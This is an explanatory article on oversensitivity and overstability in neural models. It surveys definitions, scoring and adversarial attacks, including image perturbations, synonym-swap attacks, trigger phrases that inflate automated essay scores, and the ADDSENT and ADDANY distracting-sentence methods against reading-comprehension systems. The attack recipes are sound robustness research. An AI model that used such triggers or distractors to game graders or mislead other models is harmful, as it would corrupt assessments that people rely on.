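# Overstability and oversensitivity in neural language models

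## The two errors and how to tell them apart

Oversensitivity and overstability are opposite errors that a neural language model can make when someone edits its input. A neural language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce or classify text, such as the system behind a chatbot. An oversensitive model changes its answer even though the correct answer is still the same, while an overstable model keeps its answer even though the edit has made a different one correct. The contrast between the two terms goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), and researchers have since looked for both errors in dialogue systems, essay scorers, image classifiers and large language models.

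Either error can do harm. For example, a clinic might use software to sort patients' messages into "keep the appointment" and "cancel the appointment". If a harmless rewording causes the software to classify a message as a cancellation, a patient who meant to come loses the slot. If the software doesn't respond to the word "cancel", the doctor waits for a patient who isn't coming.

### Definitions

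Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and x′ for an edited version of x. Write o for the oracle, which is the source of the correct answer for any input. Then:

- **Oversensitivity:** o(x) = o(x′), but f(x) ≠ f(x′).
- **Overstability:** o(x) ≠ o(x′), but f(x) = f(x′).

An edit that leaves the oracle's answer the same is a meaning-preserving edit, and one that alters it is a meaning-changing edit. Suppose a patient writes "I want to keep my appointment on Friday" and the software correctly answers "keep". Two possible edits and two possible reactions give four cells:

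| Edited message | Model still answers "keep" | Model now answers "cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning: "I would like to keep my Friday appointment" | Correct | Oversensitivity |
| Changed meaning: "I want to cancel my appointment on Friday" | Overstability | Correct |

The table assumes that the model got the original message right. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) and *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) are among the papers that include this in the definition as a further condition, f(x) = o(x). Gosch, Sturm and colleagues reason that a mistake on the unedited input is an ordinary misclassification, already reflected in the model's accuracy. The condition also prevents some correct answers from being counted as errors. Suppose the software wrongly answers "cancel" to the original message and still answers "cancel"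 after the patient changes "keep" to "cancel". Without the condition, this pair would count as overstability, even though the second answer is right.

With more than two possible answers, the bottom right cell can also contain mistakes. If the clinic adds a third pile, "move to another day", the software may react to the word "cancel" by choosing "move". It should have changed its answer, and it did, but the new answer is wrong, and neither definition covers that mistake.

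The definitions also require the second input to be an edit of the first, close to it in some agreed sense. Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the edit may go, such as a list of allowed word swaps. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that without such a limit, the definition of overstability would cover every ordinary mistake. Anyone could pair a correctly sorted "keep" message with an unrelated "cancel" message that the model also sorts under "keep".

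### Who decides what the correct answer is

In the formal definitions, the oracle knows the right answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a human decision-maker, or as the unknown true function from inputs to answers that learning theory assumes. In practice, the oracle is a group of people who read the edited input and say what the right answer is.

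Some edits leave an input with no ordinary answer. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle put such inputs, for instance a scribble that nobody can read as a digit, into a "garbage class", and they do not count these edits as cases of overstability. In reading comprehension, however, "this question has no answer in the text" can be the correct response, so Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, treat "no answer" as one more label. A model is then overstable if it repeats its old answer after an edit makes the question unanswerable.

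"Same meaning" is slightly misleading shorthand for "same correct answer for the task at hand". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the difference. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline changes what the tweet means, but it should not change whether the tweet is positive or negative. If the task is to decide whether two questions are equivalent, and both are about the population of England, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them changes the correct answer from yes to no. Even an edit that looks drastic can leave the correct answer unchanged. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with "bad" does not affect this, because the conclusion follows from the second half of the sentence.

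Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a substitute. A common one is a word list. Researchers assume that swapping a word for its synonym preserves the correct answer and that swapping it for its antonym changes it. Chen and colleagues use both kinds of swap and warn that both can fail. For example, "competition" is a synonym of "race" but cannot replace it in "the whole race of human kind". Another substitute is a second language model, which Tran (2026) uses in *perturber*, a software library for making controlled edits, to judge whether the original and edited texts mean the same. Gosch and colleagues work with graphs (networks of linked items), where a person can hardly tell by looking whether removing a few links changes an item's class. For artificial graphs, they know the random process that generated the data, so they can calculate the most likely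 class and treat it as the correct answer.

A test can record a correct response as an error when its word swaps don't have the intended effect. If a supposed synonym changes the meaning and the model correctly changes its answer, the test records oversensitivity. If an antonym swap doesn't change the correct answer and the model correctly keeps its answer, the test records overstability.

A looser definition doesn't need the oracle. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) defines the two errors by the size of the edit. Oversensitivity is a large change in score after a small change in the essay, and overstability is a small change in score after a large change in the essay. This is convenient for graded scores but quickly breaks down for questions with definite answers, because adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that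 can reverse the correct answer, while a thorough paraphrase may change every word and leave the answer the same. Although the two errors are called opposites, the same system can make both on different inputs, as the paper's title suggests.

### Why accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose the model answered the original input correctly. In an oversensitivity error, the model changes its answer after an edit that leaves the correct answer the same. In an overstability error, it repeats its answer after an edit that changes the correct one. In both cases the model's answer to the edited input is wrong, f(x′) ≠ o(x′), so someone who scores only the answers to edited inputs can't tell which error occurred.

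Jacobsen and colleagues show that the ambiguity goes deeper, since one and the same wrong answer can be either error depending on the starting point. Say the clinic's software answers "keep" to "I want to cancel my appointment on Friday". Coming from "I want to keep my appointment on Friday", correctly sorted as "keep", the mistake is overstability. Coming from "Please cancel my appointment on Friday", correctly sorted as "cancel", it is oversensitivity. The input and the wrong answer are identical. The label belongs to the pair. (A second starting point of this kind does not always exist. Gosch and colleagues note that a model which gives one answer to everything can never be oversensitive, wherever the edit starts.)

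Testing pairs of inputs also means the tester doesn't need the correct answer for the original input, only knowledge of how the edit should affect the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues based their testing method, CheckList, partly on metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether two outputs stand in the right relation to each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that this technique can expose weaknesses that accuracy misses. An invariance test applies an edit that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test applies an edit that should push the prediction a certain way and checks that it does.

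Only some versions of the directional test catch overstability. When Ribeiro and colleagues add "You are lame." to a tweet, they require only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive, so a model that ignores the addition passes. The England and Turkey edit is stricter because the model must give a particular new answer to pass.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers even when all the edits preserve meaning. Tran notes that an edit breaks some answers and accidentally repairs others. One edit, which swaps in easily confused words, changed around fifty answers on each model, but the net change in accuracy was close to zero on every model.

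### Why neither error rate means much alone

Return to the clinic, with its two labels, and suppose that a tester prepares 100 meaning-preserving pairs and 100 meaning-changing pairs. In each set, half the original messages ask to keep the appointment and half ask to cancel it. The oversensitivity rate is the share of meaning-preserving pairs on which the model changes its answer. The overstability rate is the share of meaning-changing pairs on which it does not. Five imaginary models would score as follows:

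| Model | Right on originals | Right on edited messages | Oversensitive | Overstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "keep" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin for every message | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Right on originals, ignores every edit | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Right on originals, switches at every edit | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Right on everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

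The first model makes no oversensitivity errors but is useless. The coin-tosser changes its answer half the time whatever the edit, so its rate for each error is about 50%. Counting only the pairs whose original the model got right doesn't change these percentages. The two models in the middle are as accurate as each other on both the original and the edited messages, but they make opposite errors.

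In the first four rows, the two error rates add up to 100%. This happens whenever a model changes its answer with a probability p that does not depend on whether the edit mattered, because its oversensitivity rate is then p and its overstability rate is 1 − p. Lowering p reduces oversensitivity but raises overstability by the same amount. The sum falls below 100% only when the model reacts more often to edits that matter than to edits that do not. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, call this goal "differential sensitivity" and want both evaluation and training to reward it. A tester also needs the accuracy on originals, since the first and third models have identical error rates.

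Gosch and colleagues make the same point formally. Their adversarial loss is the probability that some permitted edit leaves the correct class alone and makes a right answer wrong. It reaches its minimum of zero for a model with one constant answer. They therefore add a second term, the probability that some permitted edit changes the correct class while the model keeps an answer that used to be right:

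L_rob = λ₁ · L_adv + λ₂ · L_over

Here L_adv measures oversensitivity, L_over measures overstability, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. The formula does not determine what the weights should be. A clinic that loses more from missed cancellations than from false ones would choose different weights from a clinic that loses more from false ones.

### Other names for the same errors

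The literature has no settled vocabulary. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, kept the two terms from 2017 but hyphenated them. Others introduced their own terms, several of which include "adversarial example", meaning an input deliberately built to make the model get it wrong.

| Authors | Oversensitivity | Overstability |
|---|---|---|
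| Jia and Liang; Niu and Bansal | oversensitivity | overstability |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | perturbation-based adversarial examples | invariance-based adversarial examples, excessive invariance |
| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity-based adversarial examples | invariance-based adversarial examples |
| Welbl and colleagues | oversensitivity | undersensitivity |
| Chen and colleagues | fickleness | obstinacy |
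| Gosch and colleagues | adversarial examples | over-robustness |

The edits also have several names. Niu and Bansal call them "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" strategies, which are probably the clearest terms. Jacobsen and colleagues call them "nuisance" and "semantic", and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses "Oracle-Invariant" and "Oracle-Sensitive".

Chen and colleagues chose "fickle" and "obstinate" to avoid confusion, which does occur in the literature. Welbl and colleagues describe CheckList's invariance test as a check for undersensitivity, although a model fails that test by changing its answer. They also list Jia and Liang's distracting sentences among meaning-preserving edits, although Jia and Liang presented them as a test of overstability. It is therefore safer to check whether o and f changed than to rely on the name.

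### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately chose to make a model fail. Most come from researchers looking for a model's weak points, not from malicious attackers. A typo that confuses a clinic's software is an adversarial example if someone tried hundreds of typos to find it, but not if a patient happened to make it.

Tramèr and colleagues define an adversarial example most broadly, as any input made so that the model's answer differs from the oracle's. This covers both overstability and oversensitivity. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is about as broad, defining it as a modified test input that causes a model to misclassify or misbehave. But when NIST describes attacks on image classifiers in more detail, it means an altered picture that the model puts in a new class but people still recognise as the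 old one. This covers only oversensitivity, and Chen and colleagues observe that most research uses this narrower sense.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for edits that fool the current model, adds the edited inputs to the training data with their correct labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the search against the retrained model.

A developer can label a meaning-preserving edit by copying the original's label, but a meaning-changing edit makes that label wrong, so somebody has to supply a new one. If the task has only two labels, the new label is the other one, but if the answers are free text, somebody may have to write a new answer. If a developer generates only meaning-preserving edits because they are easier to label, every edited example will have the same label as its original, and a model could fit all of those labels by learning to ignore edits.

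## Why the definition of an attack on image classifiers covered only oversensitivity

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes to a photograph that people could hardly see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They altered randomly chosen photographs that one network had classified correctly until the network labelled each of them "ostrich".

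An attack on an image classifier is usually defined as a change to the image that is too small to see but changes the classifier's answer. This definition assumes that the correct answer stays the same, so it covers oversensitivity and leaves out overstability. Researchers later applied it to text.

### A change too small to matter

For an image x and a label l of the attacker's choice, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that solves this problem:

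minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the permitted range. The definition does not use the oracle o. If l is the label that the classifier already gives, the smallest solution is r = 0, so Szegedy and colleagues treat that case as trivial. To look for overstability, one would keep that case and add the condition o(x + r) ≠ o(x). This makes the problem nontrivial, because the attacker has to find a change that matters to people but does not change the classifier's answer.

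Szegedy and colleagues could leave out the oracle because, they wrote, a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". *DeepFool* (2015) leaves out the correct label as well. It defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's predicted label, and measures the classifier's robustness at that image by the size of that change.

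The best argument for the assumption comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If no pixel moves by more than that, the classifier has no good reason to treat the two images differently. They therefore capped the largest change to any single pixel at a small number ε and moved every pixel by the full amount in the most harmful direction:

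η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The cost function J measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is when the correct label is y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the answer worse. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε in these directions can change the model's internal score by εmn, so many invisible changes can have a big effect in a large image. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

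For handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, which is too large for the argument from storage to apply. They argued instead that such pictures consist of little more than ink and blank paper and that people can still read them after the change. This argument makes a claim about the oracle that has to be checked.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could still recognize digits altered by an attack. Their attack changed about 32 of the 784 pixels in a digit on average and made the network answer with a digit of their choice 97.1% of the time. People recruited online named the right digit for 95.3% of the unaltered pictures, 90% of altered pictures with fewer than 14.29% of the pixels changed, and only 71% of those above that level. The assumption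 that an altered picture still shows the same digit to people was therefore fairly safe for most of their attacks, but it became weaker as the changes grew.

### What the attacker may want

Papernot and colleagues begin broadly, with an adversary who seeks an incorrect output. That would include both errors. They then list four goals:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Does the predicted class have to change? |
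|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The classifier is less confident in its answer | No, but its confidence must fall |
| Misclassification | Any class other than the original one | Yes |
| Targeted misclassification | An input that the classifier puts in a chosen class | There may be no original input to compare |
| Source/target misclassification | A particular input ends up in a chosen other class | Yes |

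Not every goal requires a changed answer, but none requires the answer to stay the same while the correct one changes. Targeted misclassification comes closest, because an attacker could choose the original class as the target, redraw a 3 as an 8 and try to keep the classifier's answer at "3". Papernot and colleagues instead give the example of a set of speckles that the network classifies as a digit. Later surveys repeated the list of goals, among them *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) and *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

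Attackers can have ordinary reasons to want a model's answer to stay the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that the detector labels harmless. An attacker can start with a malicious program that the detector catches and modify it until the label changes, or start with a harmless program and add malicious code while keeping the label the same. Both methods could produce the same file. A list of attack goals that assumes the attacker starts with a malicious program covers only the first method.

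### How a limit on distance replaced the question about the label

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may move it by at most ε according to some measure of distance, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. The usual score is

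𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ]

where δ_adv is the most damaging permitted change that the researchers could find, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. The important detail is y, which is the correct label of the *starting* input. Nobody looks up the correct label of the altered one. The perturbation budget does that job: if the change is within ε, the rules assume that the old label still holds.

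Suppose that a permitted change does turn a 3 into an 8. The score then gets both possible reactions wrong:

| What the change does | Classifier keeps its answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the correct label the same | Scored as a success for the defence, rightly | Scored as a success for the attack, rightly |
| Changes the correct label | Scored as a success for the defence, although this is overstability | Scored as a success for the attack, even if the new answer is right |

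An unchanged answer can therefore never count against the defence. In an early example of such scoring, Szegedy and colleagues covered digits with random noise until they were hardly readable and still counted the network's answer as correct if it matched the original digit, which happened 51% of the time. Adversarial training uses the same shortcut. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as replacing the human labeller with one "that copies labels from nearby points".

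The shortcut is harmless when changes are invisible, because the bottom row of the table is then empty. When larger changes are allowed, that row may not be empty. Gilmer and colleagues add that the usual distances are a poor guide to what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but is usually a large one by these measures, and pictures at equal distances from an original can look very different from one another. Tramèr and colleagues later proved that no fixed distance can solve this problem in general.

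### Synonyms in place of small pixel changes

In text, changing a single word can change the meaning. Replacing "keep" with "cancel", for example, can reverse a message. An attacker also cannot change a word by 1/255, as they could a pixel value, and readers can see every edit. Jia and Liang drew this contrast with images in 2017, but many later attacks kept the definition used for images and looked for an equivalent in language of a small pixel change.

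Synonyms were the obvious candidate. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that all changes to text are perceptible and that a single word can drastically alter the meaning of a document. Their attack tries to get around this as follows:

1. It picks a word and finds its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding, a kind of map on which words with similar uses lie close together. The researchers adjusted the map so that a word's nearest neighbours would be its synonyms.
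2. It discards any neighbour that is more than 0.5 away.
3. It keeps the four candidates that best fit the surrounding text, according to a language model.
4. It inserts the candidate that most favours the wrong answer.

A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the most promising versions of a text, repeats these swaps for up to 20 rounds. The attack fails if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a film review, or more than 25% in a second task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the distance limit and the word limit restrict how much the text can change, as ε does for images.

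The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs. For example, changing "terrible" to "horrific" and making a few similar swaps turned the prediction for a scathing review from negative to positive. Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to judge 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. On the whole, then, these look like oversensitivity errors.

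Morris, Lifland and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They examined the same attack and TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2019, by asking people directly whether the edits had preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where an average of 4 would mean that people agreed, TextFooler scored 3.28 and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues 2.70. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a review can lose part of its meaning and still be negative. But some edits changed more than that, as when TextFooler turned praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because the model's answer changed from positive to negative, although most readers would probably agree with the new answer.

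Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and they added a grammar checker. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The grammar checker contributed little to this drop, since removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. The drop shows that the attack depended heavily on swaps that people might not accept as synonyms. It does not show how many of the original successes were invalid, because the stricter limits also rule out some harmless swaps.

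The repair still followed the scheme used for images, though. Morris and colleagues define a successful attack as an edit that fools the model and meets a set of constraints, one of which is usually that the meaning stays the same. Their example of a violation changes Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day". A test for overstability needs edits like this one, but under the meaning constraint it is a defective attack that a careful researcher discards. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reflects the same preference in its term "validity", which it measures as the share of altered texts to which people give the original label.

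Researchers were still working on better filters two years later. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that many published examples did not preserve meaning and proposed a similarity measure that was better at recognising antonyms. The basic aims remain the same in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), which seeks texts that the model misclassifies and that stay as similar to the original as possible.

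### Near misses in image research

Image researchers did find classifiers that missed what people could plainly see. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which a network confidently identifies as familiar objects. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated pictures at random and kept the one the network scored highest for each class. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable pictures that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

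The patterns suggest why this works. The picture that the network classified as a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one it classified as a baseball had red stitching on white. A picture seemed to need only the features that set a class apart from the others, not the rest of the object. Retraining did not solve the problem for digits. When Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, the network learned to recognise the old ones, but the evolutionary algorithm kept finding new ones.

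Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result with far less effort. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. The correct answer for every image was that it contained no digit, but for 98.35% of them the network gave some digit a probability above one half.

Fooling images are close to overstability, but they don't involve a pair of inputs. A fooling image doesn't start out as a picture of a starfish, so there is no earlier input that the network classified correctly. Someone could create a pair by gradually removing everything recognisable from a photograph of a starfish while the network still labelled it "starfish". Papernot and colleagues classified fooling images as targeted misclassification attacks with no source class. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) mentions inputs that people cannot recognise but focuses on those that resemble real objects,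 because these motivate most of the research.

Gilmer and colleagues came close to covering overstability through a different line of reasoning. They asked which real attackers would bother to make their changes invisible, and could not find a compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The attackers they describe range from those who may make only undetectable changes, to those who must preserve the content, to those who may submit any input.

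This definition allows for overstability, since an attacker who may submit anything doesn't need to preserve a label. But it also doesn't require a starting input. A spammer who writes an advertisement from scratch has no original message, and without one there is no way to distinguish the two errors.

### The NIST taxonomy of 2025

NIST publishes a taxonomy that is meant to give the field a common language. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), has an index of attacks that does not include overstability under any of its names. The index groups attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, into availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises and supply chain attacks. The integrity violations are evasion, black-box evasion and several ways of tampering with the training data or the model. For generative systems, such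 as chatbots, the index adds misuse violations and lists prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" among the integrity violations.

Oversensitivity has no entry either, because the index does not sort attacks by whether the model's answer changed. "Evasion" usually means fooling a trained model with a crafted input, so it would presumably include attacks that exploit overstability. But Vassilev and colleagues introduce the subject with examples of oversensitivity, such as altered stop signs that a classifier mistakes for speed limit signs.

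The executive summary also excludes failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". It therefore leaves out a model that misses the word "cancel" in an ordinary message, and one that fails when a user innocently rewords a message. The index may still change, because the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins.

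### An attacker who wants the score to stay the same

The image definition leaves out attacks that succeed when the output stays the same. In automated essay scoring, for example, a candidate who knows which words earn marks but cannot build an argument with them may want a jumble of those words to get the same score as a proper essay.

Singla and colleagues tested three scoring models on school essays written in response to eight different questions, using 100 essays per question. The models were SkipFlow, a memory network that compares each essay with stored examples, and a scorer built on the language model BERT. The researchers first estimated how much each word contributed to the score. Then they edited the essays, often on the basis of those estimates:

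| Edit | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 10% difference in score | 2% | 3% |
| Replace the words that matter most and least (10% each) with similar ones | 9.8% difference in score | 2.4% | 3% |
| Put a false statement at the start (one essay, out of 30) | 24 → 25 | 18 → 18 | 21 → 22 |
| Keep only the top 40% of words, in random order (one essay, out of 30) | 25 → 26 | 16 → 15 | 4 → 5 |

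Deleting 40% of an essay's words, starting with those that contributed least, changed the score the memory network gave by less than 1%. When shuffling the sentences did affect the score, the score went up about half the time.

To find out how the scores should have changed, Singla and colleagues showed 50 samples from each type of test to just two expert raters, both with more than five years' experience in language testing. For every overstability test except the word replacements, including those that shuffled or shortened essays, the raters always agreed that the score should go down. In their comments, they mostly explained that they could not understand the edited essays. For the word replacements, they recommended a lower score in 78% of cases.

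The same models also reacted far too strongly to some tiny edits. Singla and colleagues searched for short "trigger" phrases that would raise or lower the score of any essay they were added to. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the full scale. On another question, "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered the score 97% of the time, by an average of 0.3 of the scale. The paper reports a success rate above 95% for three-word and five-word triggers, but its detailed results for three-word triggers range from 41% to 100% for raising scores and from 14% to 81% for lowering them, depending on the model and the question.

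The raters thought that the trigger phrases should lower an essay's score slightly, so the correct score did change. SkipFlow instead raised the score by a large amount for "loyalty gratitude friendship".

The standard attack score would count the trigger phrases as successful attacks, but not the shuffled and shortened essays. Deleting 40% of the words exceeds any budget that Alzantot and colleagues allowed, so most researchers would never run that test. If they did, and compared the essay's new score with its old one, the memory network would appear extremely robust.

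## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension, 2017

The terms oversensitivity and overstability come from a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of a paragraph and asked a model the same question about it as before. The added sentence had no bearing on the answer, but models that had answered correctly often gave a different answer afterwards. This is oversensitivity by the definitions above. Jia and Liang called it overstability, and whether that label fits depends on what one compares.

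### SQuAD and the F1 score

The experiment used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph, so a model only has to mark where the answer begins and ends.

A span can be partly right, and the F1 score gives credit for that. Precision P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer. Recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found. Then:

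F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 67%. A model's overall score is its average F1 over all questions. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%.

Jia and Liang suspected that shortcuts explained much of this success. A model might look for an expression of the right type, such as a person's name, close to words from the question. In one of their examples, the question was "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" A system called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the system answered "Jeff Dean".

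### The contrast with images

The direct equivalent of invisible noise in an image would be a paraphrase. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrases because computers could not yet produce them reliably. They used meaning-changing edits instead, and set out the contrast with image research roughly like this:

| | Image classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Possible input | A photograph | "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880." |
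| Similar input | The same photograph with slight noise | "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." |
| Meaning | Same | Different |
| Model's mistake | Treats the two as different | Treats the two as the same |
| Weakness | Oversensitivity | Overstability |

The right-hand column compares two sentences, but the models in the experiment never had to compare them. They received a paragraph p and a question q with the correct answer a, and then the same question with a longer paragraph:

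(p, q, a) → (p + s, q, a)

The added sentence s must not contradict the correct answer, so Jia and Liang applied the meaning-changing edits to a copy of the question and turned the result into s. They left the original paragraph and question unchanged.

### Four ways to write a distracting sentence

Their main method, ADDSENT, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works as follows:

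1. **Change the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and replaces names and numbers with close neighbours in an embedding. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Choose a fake answer.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and assigned one fake answer to each. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify any further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
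3. **Make a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules turn questions into statements. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct and check it.** Five online workers each correct the grammar separately. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

ADDSENT then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none survives, the model gets the original paragraph, which can only help its score.

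ADDONESENT leaves out the search. It adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

ADDANY does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 score most. It makes at most six passes and stops early if the model's answer no longer shares a word with the correct one. Jia (2020) gives a five-word example in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*. Asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, a model answered "Prague", but it answered "george" after "tesla move move other george" was added.

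ADDCOMMON runs the same search with common words only and does not draw on the question.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang tested all four methods on 1,000 questions with two versions each of BiDAF and another system, Match-LSTM. The average F1 scores were:

| Added text | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| ADDCOMMON | 46.1 |
| ADDONESENT | 43.4 |
| ADDSENT | 31.3 |
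| ADDANY | 6.7 |

They also ran ADDSENT on twelve published models that they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust model reached only 46.6.

People coped much better than the models. Their F1 score fell from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 79.5 under ADDSENT, but this drop exaggerates the effect of the added sentences. ADDSENT records the worst result from up to five versions, and when five groups of people answer a question, one may well make a mistake for an unrelated reason. Under ADDONESENT, which avoids this problem, people scored 89.2, a loss of only 3.4 points.

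When a model had answered the original question exactly right but then failed under ADDSENT, it chose a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Most of the distracting sentences were grammatical and did not answer the question. Jia and Liang read 100 that had caused BiDAF Ensemble to answer incorrectly. One could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Another seven had small grammatical errors, such as the plural verb in the claim that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters".

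Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Jia reports that an ensemble built on BERT scored 91.5 on the original questions, about as well as people. It scored 61.1 under ADDSENT and 70.7 under ADDONESENT.

### Retraining on the added sentences

An obvious remedy is to include such sentences in the training data. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of ADDSENT on every training question, leaving out the human corrections because of the cost, and retrained BiDAF from scratch. They also wrote a variant for testing, ADDSENTMOD, which puts the extra sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

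| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with ADDSENT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| ADDSENT | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| ADDSENTMOD | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model seemed almost fixed until Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence. They concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

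Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, confirmed much of this with a stronger model. After training on ADDSENT, the model scored 79.6 on ADDSENT but 52.0 when the distracting sentence came first, and 46.9 on ADDSENTMOD. They then put the distracting sentences at random positions during training and drew the fake answers from all SQuAD answers of the same type. The score on ADDSENTMOD rose to 77.1, while the score on ordinary questions fell by about one point. Position mattered more than the fake answers, since the model still reached 73.7 with random positions and the old fixed answers.

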